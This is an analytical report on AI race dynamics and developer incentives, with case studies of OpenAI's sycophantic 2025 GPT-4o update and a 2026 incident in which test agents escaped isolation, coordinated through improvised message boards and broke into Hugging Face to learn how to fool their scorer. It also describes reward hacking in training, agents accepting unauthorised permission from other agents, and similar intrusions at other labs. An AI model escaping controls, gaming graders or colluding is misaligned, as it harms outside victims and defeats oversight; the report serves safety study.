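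Askell and colleagues doubt some of their own assumptions. Being first may not be worth much, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh the leader's. AI development may also continue indefinitely, in which case companies would deal with one another repeatedly and could respond to a rival's carelessness or reward its restraint. This would make cooperation easier than in a single contest. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, but they say they do not believe this and use the assumption to study a bad case.

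They identify five things that make a company likelier to be careful when its rivals could cheat:

- confidence that the others will be careful too
- a large gain if everyone is careful
- a small loss from being the only careful one
- a small gain from cutting corners while others are careful
- a large loss if everyone cuts corners

An example with invented payoffs shows how liability and trust can interact. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other company is careful. Being careful is worth 3*p* on average, and cutting corners is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Cutting corners is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so trust makes no difference. Now suppose that legal liability takes 2 away from a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful. Cutting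 corners is then worth only *p* + 1, so being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. Liability alone does not solve the problem here, but it makes being careful the better choice for a company that trusts its rival enough.

Companies sometimes set the rules themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

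Askell and colleagues complicate the argument about categories because they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe but use "structural risks" for AI's broad effects on society, such as unemployment. They treat competition separately, as something that can make companies neglect accident, misuse and structural risks.

### Do people race like this?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won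 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In the 90% version, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 each. A player who always chose Safe against one who always chose Unsafe could expect 5.4. Anyone who was sure that the other player would choose Unsafe therefore had a small reason to do the same, though both would have done far better by choosing Safe.

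Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60%, and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of their appetite for gambling would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers found afterwards, in a simple version of the analysis, that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, but they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

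The claim in their title is less secure. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only in a fuller analysis, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. Even then, the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. In the simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. A larger problem for testing the race model is that no participants developed alone, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people take more risks.

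Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, with up to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of whether real companies would cut corners.

The best evidence that competition itself lowers quality comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein could compare careful work with hurried work. They found that the most scientifically promising projects attracted the most competitors, and that scientists finished these projects faster and did them less well.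 The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. The Uber evidence has no similar comparison with people doing the same kind of work under weaker pressure to win. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures deposited since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

The prize in this race was modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a separate paper on the same field, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams who lost a race to publish received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals. If that is enough to make scientists hurry, a commercial prize many times larger might make engineers hurry too. But a poor protein structure injures nobody directly, and a later team can redo it. Unlike these scientists, an AI company also usually has customers and courts that can punish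 it for rushing.

### Who pays for the disaster

How well the race model fits a real case depends on who would be harmed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hits every firm equally. That suits a global catastrophe, but not the Uber crash, whose worst harm fell on a pedestrian. A company that bears only part of the harm has more reason to hurry than the model implies. *To regulate or not* (2019) and an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han instead make the careless player bear all the harm. This gives a company a stronger selfish reason to be careful than it would have if the harm fell on outsiders.

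For governments, the dispute is about whether losing the race would be worse than a catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies that each care about their lead over the other. Whichever pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut safety to a minimum. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the contest looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma to people who favour racing, but argues that they overestimate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that if a country considers an uncontrolled superintelligence worse than defeat by its rival, self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Racing is therefore rational only for a government with certain beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs can change.

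### A problem for each sector's regulators?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI races may well happen, but within particular sectors, where ordinary sector-specific regulation can deal with them. They also think the companies that build and use AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, they write that "in many cases, market forces will provide an adequate incentive", with regulation as a supplement.

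Self-driving cars are one of their examples. As Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises it, the contrast between the cautious Waymo and the struggles of Uber and Tesla suggests that markets often reward safety. The example has some force because car crashes are visible and people know whose car it was. But Uber was punished only after someone had died, and the prospect of punishment had not persuaded the company to keep a second operator in the car. The comparison is also not clear evidence against the race model, in which a team with a long lead can be careful. If Waymo was cautious because it was ahead, the race model would explain the contrast too.

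Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where one regulator can set a minimum standard for the whole market, as with medicines. Askell and colleagues' account suggests two reasons this can be harder for AI. First, a technology used in many industries can cause damage that no single sector's regulator is responsible for, such as a general loss of trust in online information, and it may be impossible to trace that damage to one company. Second, AI companies can move between countries fairly easily, so a government that tightens its rules may lose companies to one that does not. California's and Arizona's different rules for test cars show this problem on a smaller scale within the United States.

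The seriousness of the second difficulty depends on how governments respond to one another. Askell and colleagues mention research which found that competition between regulators can lead to stricter rules, as cooperation can. A large market can have this effect if companies would rather meet its standards than give up its customers.

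## Do the failures of 2025 and 2026 look like accidents or structural failures?

The race model predicts that a company with close rivals will knowingly accept more danger than it would alone. To find out whether this happened in a real failure, an investigator has to ask what the technical fault was, who knew of the risk, what evidence of pressure exists and who supplied it, and whether one actor could have prevented the harm. The two recent failures with the fullest records both happened at OpenAI, by then one of the companies training the most capable general AI models. In April 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, and by the end of September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed intrusions by their own models.

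### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

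OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, and others whether it is safe or whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to the training data and the use of memory, had weakened the main reward signal that was limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

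An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can reverse the result, even when both signals have some use and their scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8.

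This is a clear example of what Amodei and colleagues called a wrong objective. It is also a problem of scalable oversight, since a thumbs-up takes the user one click and reveals little about whether the advice was good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models exploit the quirks of the people who rate them instead of giving better answers, a description that also fits reward hacking.

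### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also try out each model by hand. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem.

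In 2025, the tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to measure its progress, so many kinds of unintended behaviour could not stop a launch. This emphasis on misuse counts against the view that the accident framing took over the field, especially since Amodei and Christiano had both worked on safety at OpenAI.

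Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users seemed to like it. Managers had to choose between good test results and the testers' vague doubts, and OpenAI says they launched because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, so the test largely showed that users liked a model whose training had pushed it to please them. OpenAI overruled its testers, whose doubts were the most independent evidence it had.

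In its explanations, OpenAI mentions no rival, deadline or target for user numbers. In the first, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on OpenAI's forum, the company blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. This suggests that managers underestimated the danger, a mistake that a company in no hurry could also have made.

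Later reporting gives more reason to suspect a deployment incentive, meaning a commercial, career or political reason to release a system despite doubts about its safety. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to drop other work and improve ChatGPT. An opinionated article on the trade site Built In links this to strong results from Google's Gemini 3 and a fall in ChatGPT's active users. It also mentions complaints that GPT-5, a later model, felt "clinical", which suggests that making a chatbot less warm may have a commercial cost. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that a researcher resigned over ChatGPT's advertising strategy because she saw "a potential for manipulating users". These reports show that OpenAI had reasons to want to keep users' attention, but they concern later decisions and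 do not show that anyone released the April update to increase engagement.

OpenAI could have prevented this failure alone by holding back the update. It withdrew the update a few days later without needing any rival to do the same. The case therefore fails Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test for structural risk.

The 2016 problems describe how GPT-4o came to flatter people, but they do not cover the managers' decision to trust one kind of evidence over another. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" confidently predicts that a company would soon correct its self-reinforcing advertising system. That prediction does not carry over to GPT-4o, because the early commercial signals were good and gave OpenAI no reason to look for a fault.

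### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It gave the exercises to AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

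According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls, exchanged messages, reached the internet and attacked outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

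Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff didn't find evidence that the break-in came from their own test until 20 July, a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

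Early reports said the agents were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

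All five of the 2016 problems appear in this incident.

| Problem in the 2016 paper | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Agents looked for ways to pass without doing the exercise |
| Negative side effects | Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered a break-in |
| Scalable oversight | OpenAI had automatic monitors that read agents' reasoning but did not run them on this test |
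| Safe exploration | The isolated environment, which should have made mistakes harmless, let agents out |
| Distributional shift | OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate through an official tool, and they behaved badly when they met an unofficial one |

OpenAI itself connects the incident with reward hacking, the earliest of these ideas, which it illustrates with the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points. In one training exercise for the new models, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that this sort of cheating had become more frequent as training went on.

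The exercises made matters worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, because it wanted to measure the most the agents could do.

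The 2016 paper describes one robot working in one office, while ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents, which makes rare failures more likely to occur. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping by itself and 20,000 were running, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%, and it could then tell the others how. Agents also took on goals from one another. One paused because the action it was planning looked unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted permission that it had no right to give. Some agents declined to take part, so the training had not produced the same behaviour in every run.

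The 2016 definition counts a failure as an accident only if the result was unintended. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended and that the model had not developed malicious goals. Another expert told the magazine that it was "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get that far. Both can be right, because Hobbhahn was describing the agents and the other expert was describing the company.

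### Who had seen the warning signs

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, recognised that agents were using a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff found signs of a serious compromise, took the service offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

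OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July repair did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Its on-call staff had known about it a week earlier. As at Uber, people inside the company had the information in time to act, but it did not change what the company did.

OpenAI had also decided not to use several safeguards that it gives its customers. Part of this decision had a technical reason, because a test of a model's hacking ability is uninformative if a filter blocks the hacking. But in preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its ordinary product settings could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems. In the example of 20,000 agents, making each agent a hundred times less likely to escape lowers the chance that at least one escapes from 86% to about 2%.

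OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company produced these figures itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Uber had the same advantage when it reran the Tempe crash with newer software.

The counterfactual test has a clear answer for the company, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack by running monitors that it already used elsewhere. A single employee's caution would have been less reliable. The staff on call would have delayed the agents by stopping the June run, but when OpenAI shut down the compromised service in July, the agents found a new route within days of the restart.

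### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

The strongest evidence of pressure comes from the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Months before the attack, two employees, whom the newspaper does not name, wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

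The evidence here is more direct than any for the Uber crash. It includes a written warning about the weakness that later mattered and a reply that refers to the release schedule. Executives who went ahead after such a warning would be close to recklessness on Krueger's scale, because they knew of a risk and accepted it.

The link between the emails and the attack is still incomplete. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype with no release date, so a deadline for that model cannot explain why OpenAI tested it without monitors. The rush to release other models may have set habits that spread to research tests, but nobody has shown this. Tight deadlines are also not evidence that competition caused the rush. Frenkel and colleagues quote Joshua Saxe, who thinks OpenAI "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", but he is a security executive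 at another firm and is judging from outside.

Former insiders describe rivalry more directly in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which The Indian Express published after the 13 October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Some employees who had raised security concerns came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security. These complaints were mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology rather than the containment of its agents, but they describe the same managers making the same trade-off.

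OpenAI's own reports concentrate on the models, the software and how staff passed on warnings. Its technical report acknowledges that the controls around its tests "balanced security and utility", but doesn't say whether the schedule affected that balance. The company is reviewing its response to such incidents separately. Wijk and colleagues could not answer the question about the schedule, because OpenAI's investigation process and its earlier training incidents were outside their remit. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say they marked any important omissions, but also that wanting AI companies to remain willing to invite outsiders affected some of their judgement calls in drafting.

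No public report has examined OpenAI's management the way the NTSB examined Uber's. Linch's blog post *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* asked journalists and researchers to investigate the social and organisational causes, and most of the answers so far have come from journalists.

The people best placed to explain OpenAI's decisions are now in dispute with the company. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals came too late to explain the July failure, but the three warn that their firing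 has frightened former colleagues, which could make it harder to learn how OpenAI made its decisions.

### Intrusions at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and attacked other systems without the company's knowledge, according to Frenkel and colleagues. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that its staff had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest case was in April.

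Much less is publicly known about these companies. The technical fault at Anthropic included a mistake in setting up the tests. Each company could presumably have prevented its intrusions with better isolation and monitoring. The evidence of ignored warnings and hurried testing concerns OpenAI, and similar behavior by the other companies' models doesn't show that those companies had the same history.

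The timing of the disclosures is also only weak evidence of a common cause. They came within about ten weeks, but at least one of the incidents had happened months earlier, and the news from OpenAI gave every other developer a reason to check its records. No one has published how many similar tests ended without trouble.

A shared evaluator could link the failures. If several developers had used the same outside tester and that tester's environment had a hole, four apparent failures would really be one, as with the faulty component in the example of ten developers. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said 2026 incidents involving two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests itself, so a shared tester cannot explain the best-documented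 case.

There is more support for a shared technical weakness. In February and March 2026, before any of the known intrusions, METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's summary of that study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, but not to keep them going against a determined effort to shut them down. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a problem in all the most capable current language models.

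The computer scientist Cal Newport, a sceptic about talk of rogue AI, quotes ExploitGym's finding that agents from various developers often solved an exercise by exploiting a different weakness from the one they had been given. Newport takes this as a sign that language models are unpredictable. His reading and METR's both trace the failures to how developers build these systems, so a company that was not in a hurry would face the same problem.

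The remaining explanation is shared incentives, which commentators mostly infer from the fact that all four companies compete and all four had intrusions. But the companies also build similar systems by similar methods, so this doesn't show that competition is to blame. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is usually among the first to warn about AI races, told the New York Times that the trouble was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, and blamed bad security and sloppy training. Nobody has compared AI developers under stronger and weaker competitive pressure, as Hill and Stein did with protein scientists.

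Incentives may also have helped create the technical weakness. OpenAI calls persistence valuable because agents need it for long and difficult tasks, and customers will pay for those tasks. The same persistence kept agents working on exercises that may have had no solution. If every frontier developer trains for persistence because the market rewards it, then the failure can't be assigned to either the technical or the commercial cause alone, just as neither factor in the earlier 0.2 × 0.5 calculation produced the 10% by itself. This account is plausible, but the published reports neither confirm it nor rule it out.

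Under the 2016 paper's definitions, Anthropic's misconfigured tests would be an implementation error, and the models' conduct would be reward hacking or unsafe exploration, depending on details missing from the public record. The paper's five problems do not cover a company's failure to notice for weeks or months that its test had reached real organisations. To find out why that happened, investigators would need to know who approved and monitored the tests and what deadlines they had. So far, only part of that information is public, and only for OpenAI.

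## Can one developer lower the risk by being more careful?

OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack on its own, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns the risk from the whole industry, which depends on how rivals react. In the example of ten developers, the small gain from one safe company disappeared if the others took slightly more risk, and grew if they copied it. Since 2025 the leading companies have weakened several safety promises with their rivals in mind, but they have also stopped work without waiting for others to do the same.

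### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine new models from months to days. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, but automated tests mostly check for dangers people have already thought of.

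In the same month, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under a new clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to stay more protective than the rival.

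This clause is close to a company's own version of the counterfactual test. If a rival's model already gives instructions for a weapon to anyone who asks, OpenAI prevents little by withholding them. The reasoning works less well when each company's harm adds to the total. A second company's badly contained agents can break into more victims' systems, whatever the first company's agents have done.

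In 2023 Anthropic, founded by Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, found the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single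 moment sets off an alarm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have predicted Anthropic's argument, but like Robert Work's remarks about autonomous weapons, it could describe a real constraint or be an excuse. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence of how free it was to be more careful. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

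Anthropic began a four-month delay in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. This is Amodei's own account, and a company that is months ahead can wait without falling behind, as in the race model. But the delay suggests that Anthropic could still choose to wait despite competition.

### What the pauses cost

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause, which it announced on 18 August 2026, lasted two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, so this pause probably delayed it by weeks at most.

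OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

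OpenAI wrote in its 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. Webtekno noted in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability in August and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In the autumn it postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the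 delay. In the meantime the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to security and safety work, and that more than 100 others were following.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up part of the lost time.

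Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check any of this, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it decides when the work is good enough. The blog concedes that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic mentioned it in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic listed it there among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little.

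### Which steps did rivals copy?

On 12 September Amodei announced that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether it followed its own safety practices, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest case of one company's restraint leading its main rival to commit to the same step.

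METR began assessing Anthropic under an agreement they made in October. In November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, information a company might prefer to keep from its competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both AI companies for admitting evaluators, but said that neither was giving them the full access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect.

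A company that uses evaluators gives up some secrecy and takes on some trouble, but it doesn't have to delay a release. There is much less sign that rivals copied the delays. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have tested them as carefully as it would have anyway, so the releases don't show that it took advantage of the others' pauses, but it didn't visibly join them either. Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, but no public evidence connects that decision to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

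One reason for the difference may be that companies can't see one another's standards. OpenAI says it decided on its September pause without knowing what standards its rivals applied. Embedded evaluators could help companies learn this, though information alone may not be enough. In the earlier example of two companies with invented payoffs, trust made no difference until legal liability reduced the reward for cutting corners.

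### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, before any of these pauses, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow AI development if AI began to speed up its own development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

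Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory was in a position to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within a few weeks OpenAI had paused some of its training, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Fortune (2026) described the need to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and noted the common objection that a pause would give China an advantage.

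Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* signed the statement. A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Amodei and Chris Olah, both at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Mané are not among the 867 named signatories. Their absence means little, since another 267 people signed anonymously and the statement was for employees of AI companies.

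Schulman said he signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. This matters because a company that privately wants to slow down may continue if it believes its rivals do not want to. Schulman also hoped laboratories would start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

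Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it was hardly a protest against management. A request for international tools also places no burden on a company until somebody builds them.

### Amodei in 2016 and 2026

Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper, described accidents there as faults in a system's design. A decade later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as the risks of AI and wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make them more acute. His list doesn't include competition, which he treats as something that worsens every risk on it. This is closer to the structural perspective that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019 than to treating competition as a separate category of risk.

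Two developments had persuaded him that companies needed to slow down. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the attack should not be dismissed as one company's failure, because milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He proposed that companies first accept embedded evaluators, and that those in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He also proposed that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

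This plan keeps the technical programme of 2016. Amodei wants to use the extra time to train models more reliably, understand their internal workings and test them. He says he did not ask for a slowdown earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave, so extra time would have been of little use. He and his co-authors had applied a similar standard in 2016, when they chose problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once.

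In November, Amodei (2026) linked to the 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described it as an early part of his work on AI's risks and did not disown it. He wrote that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of that sentence could have appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the paper does not discuss a developer's willingness to hold a system back.

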